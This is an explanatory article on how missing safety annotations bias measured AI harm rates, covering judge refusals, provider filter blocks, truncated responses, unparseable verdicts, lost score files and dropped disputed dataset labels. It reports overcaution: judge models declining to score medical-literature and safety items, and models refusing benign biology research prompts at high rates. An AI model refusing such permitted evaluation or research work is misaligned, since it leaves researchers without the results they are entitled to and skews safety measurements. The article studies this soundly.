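# Missing safety annotations and the bias they introduce in AI harm measurement

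## Harm rates and the three ways an annotation can be missing

A harm rate is the share of an AI system's outputs that are harmful. An output may be a single response, a whole conversation or a run of an agent, which is a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line. To measure the rate, evaluators collect a set of outputs, obtain a safety annotation for each one (a recorded judgement of whether it is harmful) and divide the number judged harmful by the total. A person can make the judgement, but a second language model or a classifier, known as a judge, now often does. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) notes that judges have replaced human annotators across much of AI evaluation.

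Some outputs never get a usable annotation because a server goes down, the judge's reply can't be parsed, or the judge declines to assess the text. A common response is to leave those outputs out and compute the rate from the rest. Statisticians call this a complete-case analysis, and it is the most common treatment of missing data in epidemiology, according to *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression* (Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter, 2015). It gives the right rate if the dropped outputs are about as harmful as the rest. We have reason to doubt that for safety annotations, because whatever makes an output harmful can also stop the judge from scoring it.

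### Population, numerator and denominator

The population of a harm rate is all the outputs the rate is meant to describe, such as every response a model gave to a fixed list of prompts. The numerator is the number of those outputs that are harmful under a stated criterion. The denominator is the total number of outputs in the population, whether or not anyone scored them.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a published attack success rate, the fraction of adversarial prompts that get a model to misbehave, as an estimate of a quantity in a population. That quantity is undefined until someone specifies the criteria for success, the distribution of harmful requests behind the test prompts, and the conditions of the attack. The judge only approximates the criteria, often poorly.

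The criterion for harm can be a simple score cut-off. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, GPT-4o scores each response from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counts as harm. The small open model Mistral-7B has a harm rate of 100% in that study, but this rate covers only the 23 calls that counted as "admitted". The 95% confidence interval, 85.7% to 100%, also applies only to admitted calls.

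Coverage is the share of the population that has a usable safety annotation. A 2% harm rate with 99% coverage looks the same in a results table as a 2% harm rate with 60% coverage, unless the table also reports coverage.

### Harmful, safe and not scored

An output in the population can be scored as harmful, scored as safe, or not scored, but many records can represent only two of these states. The judge that Chouldechova and colleagues define, for example, maps every response to 0 or 1. This is a normal way to set up the problem, but it leaves a programmer with no value to record when the judge fails on a response.

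What happens then depends on the software's default. NVIDIA's documentation for its NeMo Evaluator describes a function that marks a response as waiting for a judge. The function returns "correct: False" along with a separate flag, and a later step sends the flagged responses to the judge. Anyone who reads the first field alone, before that step or after it has failed, sees a wrong answer where no verdict exists. The same design in a field called "harmful" would turn every unscored output into a safe one. This is fail-open accounting, and it can happen without anyone choosing it. (Fail-closed accounting is the reverse policy of counting unscored outputs as harmful.)

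Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records these states separately. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* allows a scorer to return a verdict, raise an error, or return an explicit "unscored" value, which the software stores as NaN ("not a number"). The policy gives an example with four samples: a correct answer, an incorrect answer, a scoring error, and a grader reply that the scorer could not parse. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, based on the two samples with verdicts. It also reports two scored samples and one unscored sample, but records the error in a separate field. A reader who calculates coverage from those two counts would therefore get two thirds, although only half of the samples have verdicts.

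Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, follow the same principle in a study of judges that look for harm in agent runs. If a judge never saw the relevant evidence, they treat its verdict as undefined, "an abstention, not a no-harm", and they report coverage beside recall. In their browser environment, the two judges under comparison both returned verdicts on only 49 of 75 runs. They exclude crashed runs because scoring a crash as harmless would credit every judge with a success it did not earn. This is defensible if the rate is about completed runs, but if it is about all attempted runs, crashed runs belong in the population as unscored runs.

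### A wrong annotation is a different problem

Judges also make mistakes on the outputs they do score, and there is a separate literature on that. Its central formula, as Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives it, carries over to harm as

judged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

where sensitivity is the chance that the judge flags a harmful output and specificity is the chance that it passes a safe one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) has an example with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. That judge overstates any true rate below 75% and understates any above it. The example concerns correct answers, but at a true harm rate of 2% the same judge would report about 31%, nearly all of it false alarms.

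If evaluators know the judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct the judged rate. They add specificity to it, subtract 1, and divide by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The divisor measures how informative the judge is, and Fiedler warns that the correction becomes unstable when the divisor is small. He measured a divisor of 0.094 for one judge on one model's answers to biology questions, which makes that judge close to useless on those answers.

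None of this helps with a missing annotation, because the correction adjusts verdicts and an unscored output has none. The error rates also usually come from outputs the judge scored, so they may not apply to outputs it did not score. Even if the judge is right about every output it scores, the published rate could be half the true rate. To keep the two problems separate, we assume from here on that every recorded verdict is correct.

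### Why the annotation is missing

Whether dropping the unscored outputs biases the harm rate depends on why their scores are missing. The standard terms for these reasons go back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which examines when an analyst can ignore the process that made data go missing. In this section, H is whether an output is harmful, R is whether it has a score, and X is the set of features that the log holds for every output, such as prompt category, length or time of day.

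Annotations are missing completely at random (MCAR) if the chance of being scored is the same for every output, whatever its H and X:

P(R = 1 | H, X) = P(R = 1)

A random server outage can leave safety annotations missing completely at random (MCAR). If the judge's server drops out for ten minutes, the outputs that reach it during that time go unscored. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, an introductory text, gives the similar example of a weighing scale whose batteries run out. The outage must be unrelated to the queue, though. If the test software sends the high-risk prompts last and the server fails near the end, the missing annotations are for high-risk prompts and are no longer MCAR.

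They are missing at random (MAR) if the chance of being scored may vary with the recorded features but, among outputs alike in those features, does not vary with harm:

P(R = 1 | H, X) = P(R = 1 | X)

The name "missing at random" is unfortunate, since the gaps can be very uneven. For example, a judge may often fail on long responses, while the log records the length of every response. Long responses may well be more harmful on average, because a full set of instructions takes more words than a refusal. But if the judge's failures depend only on length, the scored responses of a given length are a fair sample of all responses of that length, so an analyst can estimate the harm rate separately at each length.

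The assumption has a second half, which is that every kind of output must have a nonzero chance of being scored. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) requires this as well as MAR in its study of ratings that users of a language model may choose not to give. A judge with a hard length limit breaks this requirement because there are no scored responses above the limit to learn from. The judge in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) also broke it by refusing to score two of six safety items, whatever the tested model had answered. The item number fully explains those gaps, but it can't help fill them because neither item has any scores.

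Annotations are missing not at random (MNAR) if the chance that a response is scored depends on H even after conditioning on X. This happens when a judge declines to score the most harmful text. For example, two responses to the same prompt may match in length and everything else the log records, but one is vague and the other gives working instructions for a weapon. The judge scores the vague one and declines the other. Comparing responses within a prompt category or length group can't recover the missing harm scores, because the scored responses in each group are the milder ones.

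*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) describes the same problem in bail decisions. If the court keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that defendant would have reoffended on release, and the court may have based its decision on factors that aren't in any dataset.

Statisticians have not always defined these terms in the same way. Rubin's paper does not contain the term MCAR. It pairs "missing at random" with a further condition, "observed at random". *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) explains that the two conditions together amount to one version of what people now call MCAR. It also identifies two meanings of MAR, one concerning only the pattern of missing values that actually occurred and the other concerning every pattern that could have occurred. The statisticians Heitjan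 and Diggle disagreed in print about whether a dataset with no missing values was MAR. Heitjan said it was, while Diggle said it was not, because the process could have dropped values according to their size. Diggle's reading seems more useful for harm measurement, because a judge that scored every output in one run may still decline to score the worst outputs in the next.

Under these definitions, the category also depends on both why the annotation is missing and what the log records, so logging one more feature can change a problem from MNAR to MAR. For example, if nobody records response length, the judge that fails on long responses is no longer a MAR case, because length still affects both harm and missingness and the analyst can't control for it.

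Hughes, Heron and colleagues (2019), in *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses*, point out that observed data can refute MCAR, by showing that recorded features predict the gaps, but cannot separate MAR from MNAR. Separating them takes knowledge of how the gaps arose, or new scores for some of the unscored outputs. Knapp (2019), in *Almost All Missing Data Are MNAR*, argues that nearly all missing data are MNAR. That claim is hard to assess across every field, but MNAR is a sensible starting suspicion for judges that read harmful text, since harmfulness is the property they react to.

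### How large the error is

The size of the error follows from counting. Let m be the missing share, which is 1 minus coverage. Of N outputs, (1 − m)N have scores and mN do not. The harmful outputs number (1 − m)N × scored rate among the first group and mN × unscored rate among the rest. Add them and divide by N:

true rate = (1 − m) × scored rate + m × unscored rate

The complete-case rate is just the scored rate. Subtract the true rate from it and most of the terms cancel:

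complete-case error = m × (scored rate − unscored rate)

A negative error means the published rate is too low. Survey statisticians use the same identity for unanswered questions. In *Evaluating the Impact of Imputations for Item Nonresponse*, Seastrom, Kaufman and Lee write the bias of a survey mean as the nonresponse rate multiplied by the gap between respondents and nonrespondents. Low coverage alone therefore does not make a rate wrong. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) likewise notes that falling response rates increase the potential for bias but not necessarily the bias itself.

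Under MCAR, the two rates differ only by chance, so the expected error is zero. Under MAR, they are equal within each group of similar outputs, but the pooled rate can still be wrong because groups with poor annotation coverage get too little weight. Under MNAR, the rates are no longer equal even within groups.

Suppose Model A gives 10,000 responses, 8,000 to low-risk prompts and 2,000 to high-risk ones, and a judge scores 9,000 of them.

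| Prompts | Responses | Scored | Unscored | Coverage | Harmful among scored | Complete-case rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 8,000 | 7,800 | 200 | 97.5% | 78 | 1.0% |
| High-risk | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 60.0% | 102 | 8.5% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90.0% | 180 | 2.0% |

The complete-case rate is 180 out of 9,000, or 2.0%. Coverage differs too much between the two kinds of prompt for MCAR to be credible. High-risk prompts make up 20% of the population but only 13% of the scored responses, so 2.0% is probably too low even under MAR.

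The error in the published rate depends on the harm rate among the 1,000 unscored responses, which the table does not contain. If we assume that rate is 20%, then 200 of them are harmful, the total is 380 harmful responses out of 10,000, and the true rate is 3.8%. The formula gives the same result, since 0.1 × (2% − 20%) is an error of −1.8 percentage points. If the unscored responses were instead harmful 2% of the time, the published rate would be correct.

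An ordinary confidence interval does not reveal this bias. For 180 harmful responses in 9,000, the interval runs from about 1.7% to 2.3%, and an error of 1.8 points is about twelve standard errors. In a way, a larger evaluation makes the problem worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong number. Chen and colleagues point out that a classifier's error rate on labelled cases likewise need not approach its true error rate, however large the sample grows.

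### The same error in odds

The identity above needs the harm rate among unscored outputs, which is awkward to reason about. It's sometimes easier to ask how likely the judge is to miss each kind of output. Let harmful outputs go unscored with probability u1 and safe ones with probability u0, and let p be the true rate. The share of all outputs that are both harmful and scored is p(1 − u1). The share that are safe and scored is (1 − p)(1 − u0). Dividing one by the other gives the odds of harm among the scored outputs:

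complete-case odds = true odds × (1 − u1) / (1 − u0)

The direction of the bias depends on whether the fraction is above or below 1. If the judge leaves harmful outputs unscored more often than safe ones, the fraction is below 1 and the published rate is too low. A pipeline that mostly sends suspicious outputs to reviewers leaves safe ones unscored, so its complete-case rate is too high. If u1 and u0 are equal, there is no bias, however large they are.

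In the worked example, with 200 harmful responses among the unscored, u1 is 200 out of 380, or 53%, and u0 is 800 out of 9,620, or 8%. The fraction is 0.52. Odds and rates are nearly equal when harm is rare, so the complete-case rate should be about 0.52 times 3.8%, or 2.0%. The 3.8% figure is based on the assumption that the judge fails to score about half of the harmful responses and one in twelve of the safe ones. People who know the judge can debate whether that is plausible.

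If u1 and u0 are the same for two groups of outputs, the fraction cancels in the ratio of the two groups' odds. Bartlett and colleagues show this for logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. When missingness depends only on the outcome, the estimated odds ratios are correct in large samples, but the estimated baseline level is not. Epidemiologists rely on this when they deliberately recruit more sick people than healthy ones. A harm rate is a level, so this result does not remove bias from it.

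### Why rare harms make small gaps matter

Seastrom and colleagues note that a survey mean is approximately unbiased if the share of nonrespondents is small. In absolute terms this is true of harm rates too, as the error can never exceed m. But a reader of a harm rate usually cares about its relative size, whether the system is twice as harmful as the figure suggests. Dividing the identity for the true rate by the scored rate gives

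true rate / complete-case rate = 1 + m × (k − 1)

where k is the unscored rate divided by the scored rate. Since no rate can exceed 100%, k can be at most 1 divided by the scored rate. When half of the scored outputs have the property in question, k cannot pass 2. When one in a thousand has it, k can reach 1,000.

Suppose two evaluations of 10,000 outputs each leave 100 unscored, so both have 99% coverage. In the first, an accuracy test, 4,950 of the 9,900 scored answers are correct. The true accuracy must then lie between 49.5% and 50.5%, and hardly anyone would care about that uncertainty. In the second, a harm test, 10 of the 9,900 scored outputs are harmful. If just 10 of the 100 unscored outputs are also harmful, the harm rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

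For a rare harm, the number of unscored outputs should be compared with the number of known harmful ones. In the worked example, the 1,000 unscored responses outnumber the harmful responses the judge found by more than five to one, even though 1,000 seems small compared with 10,000.

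## Outputs that go unscored in an evaluation run

In the evaluation of Model A, the test software sends a high-risk prompt to the company that hosts the model and receives a response. It then puts the prompt and response into a new message, adds instructions on what counts as harm, and sends it to the judge. A short piece of code called a parser looks for the verdict in the judge's reply and writes "harmful" or "safe" to a score file. A final script computes the rate from that file. A score can go missing at any of these steps. Some losses, such as a deleted file, affect safe and harmful responses about equally. Others happen because of what the text contains, and these bias the rate.

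### The provider blocks the request

AI companies often run a separate safety filter on their API, the interface through which other software uses a hosted model. If the filter blocks a prompt, the test software gets an error or an empty response, so there is no text to judge.

Whether a response blocked by a filter counts as missing data depends on what the harm rate covers. If the rate covers the deployed system, the filter is part of that system, and a user who sent the same prompt would have got the same empty response, so the block counts as a safe outcome in the denominator. If the rate covers only the model, the output is unscored because the block hides what the model would have written. A company that plans to run the model behind a different filter needs this second rate.

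Suppose the provider blocks 300 of 1,000 prompts, and 35 of the other 700 responses are harmful. The deployed system has a harm rate of 3.5%. A script that treats blocks as errors and drops them gives 5.0%, which is too high for the deployed system. But 5.0% is probably too low for the model on its own, because the filter removed the prompts that looked most dangerous. (A filter can also stop a response partway through. Any text that has already reached the user still needs a score.)

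These blocks can dominate a result. *RefusalBench* put identical prompts about biological research to 19 frontier models in May 2026, and strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's API than elsewhere (with an interval of about 6 to 78 after accounting for repeated answers from the same model). Nearly all of Anthropic's strict refusals (99.8%) carried the same safety-policy reason code. The researchers attribute this more to the access path than to the model's weights. If they are right, the same model could have a very different refusal rate through another access path.

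Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the launch article for an index of how well models refuse harmful requests, separates API refusals from model refusals. The index's stated aim is to simulate how a motivated actor could engage with each model, so proprietary models run on their developers' own endpoints, while open-weight models run locally without safety classifiers. It makes sense to treat an API refusal as an outcome for that purpose, since it is what the actor would get. But the index therefore compares some models with their filters on against others that have none. Someone who wants to compare the models themselves needs a separate count of API refusals and should treat them as missing.

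### The response is cut off

Evaluators set a maximum response length in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A response that reaches the limit stops, often mid-sentence. Evaluators may drop the incomplete response, leaving it unscored, or send it to the judge, which then scores only the part that was written.

The same token limit can affect some models more than others. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, compares it with four other models that divide text into tokens differently, so the amount of text in 512 tokens varied between models. The limit cut off up to 32% of responses. The researchers noticed because they had recorded each response's token count and whether it was cut off. They then regenerated all five models' responses with a 1,024-token limit.

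Cut-off responses can also be worse than the rest. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small base models, Granite and Qwen, to coach dental hygiene students. They trained each on three amounts of data and collected 200 responses from each of the six versions, 1,200 in total. The limit was 1,536 tokens, three times the median length of a training response. Only 35 responses reached it, all from two versions of Qwen, and nearly all of them had continued past the feedback into repeated, unrelated or invented text.

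DeShong and colleagues kept the 35 cut-off responses in and had the judges score them as they stood. One judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, flagged a hallucination in 51% of them, compared with 18% of the other 365 responses from the same two versions. Dropping the cut-off responses would have lowered the overall hallucination rate from 21% to 18%. The gap was smaller for the other four judges, down to about one percentage point, so the size of the effect depends a lot on the judge.

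Harmful responses probably reach the length limit more often than refusals because they tend to be longer, so dropping cut-off responses should lower the measured harm rate. Scoring the fragments may also lower it, if the dangerous part would have come after the cut. The added expense of a higher limit is small compared with the risk of this bias, and the truncation flag shows whether the limit was high enough.

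### The judge declines

A judge is usually a general-purpose language model with its own safety training, behind its own provider's filter. Because its input contains the harmful request and perhaps a harmful answer, the model may refuse to score the output, or the filter may block the input.

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often judges decline to score an item. To test whether rewording a judge's instructions changes its verdict, they gave 880 human-labeled items to 25 judges, using two wordings and repeating each. In one of the four tasks, judges had to decide which of two passages from a collection of COVID-19 research better answered a query. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about a quarter of these calls. Claude Opus 4.7, also from Anthropic, declined 5.1%, and the other 23 judges, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, declined none. All judges received the same prompts, so the difference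 comes from the judges or their providers.

Nothing in this task was harmful in the sense of a safety evaluation, but its medical subject matter was apparently enough to trigger refusals. The researchers conclude that the missing verdicts are not missing at random and that verdicts on sensitive topics are the most likely to be missing. The first conclusion is well supported. The evidence for the second is suggestive, but it comes mainly from refusals in this one task.

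They also checked whether the refusals had distorted their comparison of the three Claude judges. On the 187 of 250 items that all three had answered under both wordings, the stability estimates changed by at most 0.008. This is reassuring about the comparison, but it doesn't show what the judges would have decided on the items they declined, so the researchers also give worst-case bounds. They point out that changing the wording can determine whether a judge answers. Evaluators may therefore be able to get scores for some refused items by rewriting the judge's instructions.

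The Manacá judge, a Claude model, was scoring six models' responses on a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions in several categories. It refused to score two of the six safety items. This was easier to miss because the reporting script still averaged the safety category from the other four items, and nothing in the report showed the change. When the researchers searched their older reports for the same refusal signal, they found it in all eight of the project's MT-Bench judgement files.

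The refusal went unnoticed for so long partly because Anthropic's API returns refusals as successful responses (HTTP status 200) with "refusal" as the stop reason, so code that checks only for errors misses them. The corrected report gives the number of scored items in each cell of its results table and the number of judge refusals for each model.

The same two items are missing for all six models, so the models can still be compared on the other four. On those four, the new model averages 9.00 out of 10 and its strongest rival 9.75, a total gap of three points that the two missing items could easily reverse. The larger problem is that the average covers only the prompts the judge would accept, so a model that gave dangerous answers to the other two would get the same safety score.

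A content filter can also block a request to the judge before the judge sees it. In DataRobot's *safety_refusal* benchmark, a judge grades an agent's answers to harmful prompts as safe (1) or unsafe (0). According to its documentation, the company's content filter can reject some adversarial prompts with an error. The benchmark treats this as a failure on the judge's side and marks the item inconclusive. A score of 0 would have counted the agent's answer as unsafe even though it had not been judged.

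This seems the right rule, and it shows why the log has to record which call failed. The same filter can reject a prompt at two points in an evaluation, on its way to the tested model and on its way to the judge. In a test of a deployed system, the first rejection is a safe outcome, but the second is a missing annotation, because the tested model has already answered and its answer may be harmful. Software that stores both as "blocked" mixes known safe outcomes with unknown ones, and software that records any failed run as a failed attack counts both as safe. Inconclusive items must also stay in the denominator, or the result is again a complete-case rate.

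Judge refusals are the losses in a run most likely to depend on harmfulness, but the evidence for this is indirect. In the Manacá evaluation the prompt decided whether the judge refused, and in the COVID-19 task the topic probably did. Neither study shows a judge scoring a mild response but refusing to score a dangerous one to the same prompt. That pattern would make the annotations MNAR even after an analyst has accounted for the prompt. It is plausible, since the judge and its filter read the response as well as the prompt. To test for it, evaluators could give a judge several responses to the same prompt, with different, known levels of harmfulness, and count the refusals at each level.

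### The parser finds no verdict

Sometimes the judge answers, but the parser can't turn the answer into a score. In the COVID-19 task, 168 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 1,000 calls gave a reply that the parser could not map to either passage. Another 249 were refusals, and the remaining 583 gave a verdict, so coverage was 58.3%.

Bellibatlu and colleagues count refusals and unreadable replies separately. A script that combined them would report a format error rate of 41.7%, but the rate is 22.4% among the 751 calls that the judge answered. The two failures also need different fixes, since clearer formatting instructions may fix an unreadable reply but won't prevent a refusal triggered by the content.

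Identifying refusals takes some care because providers label them differently. Anthropic uses "refusal", many APIs that follow OpenAI's format use "content_filter", and Google uses codes such as "SAFETY". Software that recognises only one of these labels would record no refusals for the other providers' judges. The study also counts only the refusals that a provider flagged. If a judge writes "I can't assess this text", the provider treats the reply as complete, and the study counts it as unreadable. Some of the 23 judges with no recorded refusals may have declined in this way.

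Many parse failures have nothing to do with harm. In the COVID-19 task, the parser could not read 32.7% of Sonnet's replies on one side of the wording comparison and 12.2% on the other. Two of the five instruction templates for that task do not tell the judge to reply with the letter alone, so the judge may add an explanation that the parser can't handle. A token limit can also cause parse failures, because a judge that reasons before it answers may run out of tokens before it reaches a verdict. The fragment may then be logged as its answer. The researchers therefore gave every judge 1,024 tokens.

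Other failures are more likely to bias the results. A few judges answered "UNCLEAR" for some items, and the parser rejected it because it was not a permitted answer. In a harm evaluation, judges would probably give that answer most often for borderline responses, so dropping those items would skew the sample toward easy cases.

In the dental study, each judge should have produced 8,400 scores by rating 1,200 responses on seven measures. The two judges that the researchers used through commercial chat interfaces had no missing scores. Gemma-4-31B-it, which ran on local hardware, had 137, Qwen3.8-27B had 54 and Granite-4.2-30B had 7. Gemma's missing scores were spread across 125 responses, so an analyst who kept only responses with all seven scores from Gemma would lose 10.4% of the 1,200 responses, although only 1.6% of Gemma's scores are missing.

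When DeShong and colleagues reran the missing items on the local judges, the same items went unscored again. They had set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0, so a judge should give much the same reply to the same input each time. The rerun therefore rules out a passing fault such as a dropped connection and suggests that something about the inputs was responsible, but it doesn't identify what. Repeating the call unchanged won't produce the missing scores, so evaluators would have to change the prompt, the token limit, the parser or the judge.

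Gemma's missing scores were more common with longer prompts, and 107 of the 137 were on correctness and completeness, the two measures for which the judge also had to read a reference answer. Gemma failed to score completeness for 5 of the 35 cut-off responses (14%), compared with 50 of all 1,200 (4%). These are only five cases, but they suggest that poor responses lost their scores more often than good ones. Missing scores were much less of a problem on the safety measure. In the main comparison, 398 of the 400 responses had safety scores from all five judges.

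The number of missing scores also depends on how strict the parser is. The dental judges were supposed to choose one of five values from 0 to 1, but Qwen3.8-27B gave other numbers 671 times. The researchers rounded each of these to the nearest permitted value, which changed no judge's average on any measure by more than 0.015. A parser that rejected them would have left 725 gaps for that judge instead of 54. Bellibatlu and colleagues' parser never rounds. Either policy is defensible, but two evaluations with different parsers can have very different coverage even if their judges gave identical outputs.

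### The score file is lost or incomplete

A run can also stop early. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran out of API credit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had finished 44 of the 260 rows in one task and Claude Opus 4.7 had finished 170. Their software did not compute a result for either model because both counts were below the minimum sample size the researchers had set.

Running out of money or losing a server partway through a run can bias the harm rate if the high-risk prompts come last in the queue, even though neither event depends on how harmful any particular response is. If evaluators shuffle the prompts first, the completed prompts are a random sample of the full set, so the harm rate computed from them is less precise but not biased. Shuffling adds no expense and also protects against bias from corrupted files.

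When a judge labels items in batches, a missing label in the middle of a list can also shift every later label to the wrong item. The same researchers sent some items to a judge fifty at a time, in 102 batches, and one batch came back eight labels short. They rejected it and sent it again to avoid this misalignment. If they had kept it, the eight missing labels could have caused dozens of wrong annotations that would not have appeared in a count of missing scores. Including an identifier with each label prevents this problem.

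### When small losses can be ignored

Evaluators often ignore a few percent of failed calls, which is reasonable for some questions. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied whether judges change their scores when only the presentation of an answer changes, for example when a note says that other reviewers liked it. They compared seven judges' scores for two versions of the same answer, using 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks. In one experiment they altered a judge's internal activations and accepted alterations that kept output validity at 0.93 or higher, so their design tolerates some unusable replies.

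That tolerance is much easier to defend here than it would be for a harm rate, because they measure the difference between two versions of an answer. If failures are rare and affect both versions equally, the errors in the two averages largely cancel. Most of their questions also come from tests of mathematics, science and common sense, which are unlikely to make a judge refuse.

Harm rates can be biased even when the same share of outputs goes unscored for every model or test condition, because the bias depends on how evenly the losses fall on harmful and safe outputs. Suppose a judge leaves 3% of the outputs unscored for each of two models with 10,000 outputs apiece. Among each model's 9,700 scored outputs, the first has 97 harmful ones and the second has 194, giving complete-case rates of 1.0% and 2.0%. If half of the unscored outputs are harmful for both models, the true rates are about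 2.5% and 3.4%. The difference between the models is still roughly one percentage point, because the errors in the two rates nearly cancel when one is subtracted from the other. But each published rate is far too low, and the second model is 1.4 times as harmful as the first instead of twice as harmful.

### Reconciling the counts

Most of these losses are easy to find if evaluators count the items at each step. The procedure below takes little extra code.

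1. Before the run, give every planned output an identifier and save the full list with its prompt categories. This list fixes the denominator, so a script can't shrink it later.
2. Save each response with its stop reason and token count. Save the judge's raw reply as well, because a better parser may be able to read it later.
3. Give every output either a verdict or one reason code for its absence. Blocks of the tested model's response and blocks of the judge's call need different codes. So do judge refusals, unreadable replies, cut-off text and lost files.
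4. Decide before looking at the results whether a blocked response is a safe outcome or a gap, based on whether the rate is about the deployed system or the model.
5. Count the planned, generated, judged and parsed outputs, separately for each prompt category, and compare the parsed count with the number of verdicts in the final file. Each count should equal the one before it minus the losses with a reason code. If it doesn't, the software should stop and not print a rate.
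6. Repair or rerun what can be recovered, and flag the rest.

The check in step 5 should also fail when it can't read its input. Bellibatlu and colleagues built their dataset checks this way so that a check that measured nothing could not be mistaken for one that found no problems. The last step follows the audit rule in the dental study, which is to repair, rerun or flag any set of scores with gaps.

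The counts for Model A might look like this. The totals come from the worked example, but the split by cause is invented for illustration.

| Count | Low-risk | High-risk | All | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | – |
| Generated | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Judged | 7,980 | 1,360 | 9,340 | 660 judge refusals or blocked judge calls |
| Parsed | 7,880 | 1,220 | 9,100 | 240 unreadable replies |
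| In the score file | 7,800 | 1,200 | 9,000 | 100 in a lost file |

The lost file removed 1% of the planned outputs in each category, as expected from an accident unrelated to content. The unreadable replies are more of a concern because they affected about 1% of the low-risk outputs and 7% of the high-risk ones. Judge refusals and blocks left 0.25% of the low-risk outputs and 32% of the high-risk ones unscored.

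Evaluators could probably recover the lost file by judging those 100 responses again, and they could probably recover many of the unreadable replies with a better parser. If they recovered all 340, coverage would rise from 90.0% to 93.4%. The judge would have refused to score the remaining 660 outputs, or its filter would have blocked them. Of these, 97% would be responses to high-risk prompts, compared with 80% of the unscored outputs before the recovery.

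## Harm labels missing from evaluation sets and training data

In this section, a harm label is a safety annotation stored with a dataset item, which may be a prompt, a response, a social media post or a video. Evaluators who run their own tests can log why each output went unscored, but people who download a labelled dataset usually can't, because whoever built it has already dealt with the gaps, often by deleting items or filling in a default. These choices affect published harm rates indirectly, since evaluators use labelled datasets to measure a judge's accuracy and developers use them to train judges and safety filters.

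### Items that annotators disagree about

Dataset builders often ask several people to label each item and keep the majority answer. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) used this method in *WILDGUARD* to build WildGuardTest, a test set for moderation tools. They started with 1,725 prompt-response pairs. Three annotators judged whether each prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the response was a refusal. The researchers then removed items on which no two annotators agreed.

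If three annotators choose between two answers, at least two must agree. Items could fail the agreement test only because annotators could also answer "unsure". A typical removed item would have one vote each for harmful, safe and "unsure", so the rule removes borderline cases almost by definition.

The released data may still contain some of these items. The paper's breakdown by harm category lists 754 harmful and 945 benign prompts, which is 26 short of 1,725. A later study of moderation models, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), lists the same 754 harmful prompts but 971 safe ones, which add up to 1,725. Most likely, 26 prompts stayed in the file with an empty label field, and the later study's code treated them as safe. The later study also gives all 1,725 responses a harm label, but the annotators had agreed even less about responses than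 about prompts, so some of those labels are probably blanks too.

(Rao and colleagues also give a second set of counts that does not fit 1,725 pairs: 1,756 labels for prompt harm, 1,766 for response harm and 1,777 for refusal. These may describe another version of the set. The totals differ by question, as they would if an item lost only the label that annotators disagreed on.)

It makes little difference here whether the 26 prompts without a harm label are excluded or counted as safe. The share of harmful prompts is 44.4% in the first case and 43.7% in the second. Only 1.5% of the prompts lack a label, and prompts that split the annotators are perhaps harmful half the time, which is close to the rate among the labeled prompts.

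The same rule would distort the harm rate much more in a sample of ordinary traffic. Suppose 1% of the scored items are harmful, and the builders have again removed 1.5% of all items, half of them harmful. The true rate is then 0.985 × 1% + 0.015 × 50%, or about 1.7%, so the published rate of 1% is about two fifths too low.

If most items in a dataset are harmful, removing disputed ones can raise the measured harm rate. For *MetaHarm*, Jo and Wojcieszak (2025) collected 19,422 YouTube videos that they had reason to suspect were harmful. Trained student experts, GPT-4-Turbo and paid crowdworkers each labelled the videos. At least two of these three groups agreed on 17,999 videos, of which 78% were labelled harmful. All three agreed on 5,698, of which 90% were labelled harmful. Someone who kept only the unanimous labels because they seemed most reliable would discard two thirds of the 17,999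 videos and raise the harm rate by 12 percentage points.

Annotators can also disagree about the category of harm. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test set for the gaming platform Roblox with 25 violation categories. Three policy experts labelled each response, and at least two had to agree on a label. Under a rule like this, a response that all three experts consider harmful could end up without a label if each expert names a different category. A dataset builder can still record the response as harmful by having the experts vote on harm before they vote on category.

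Items whose labels are disputed tend to concern particular subjects. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which describes the moderation system OpenAI built in 2022, cites earlier work in which anti-racist and feminist activists systematically disagreed with crowdworkers about what counted as hate speech. Removing disputed items would therefore remove a larger share of the hate speech than of, say, the explicit sexual content, and an overall coverage figure wouldn't show this.

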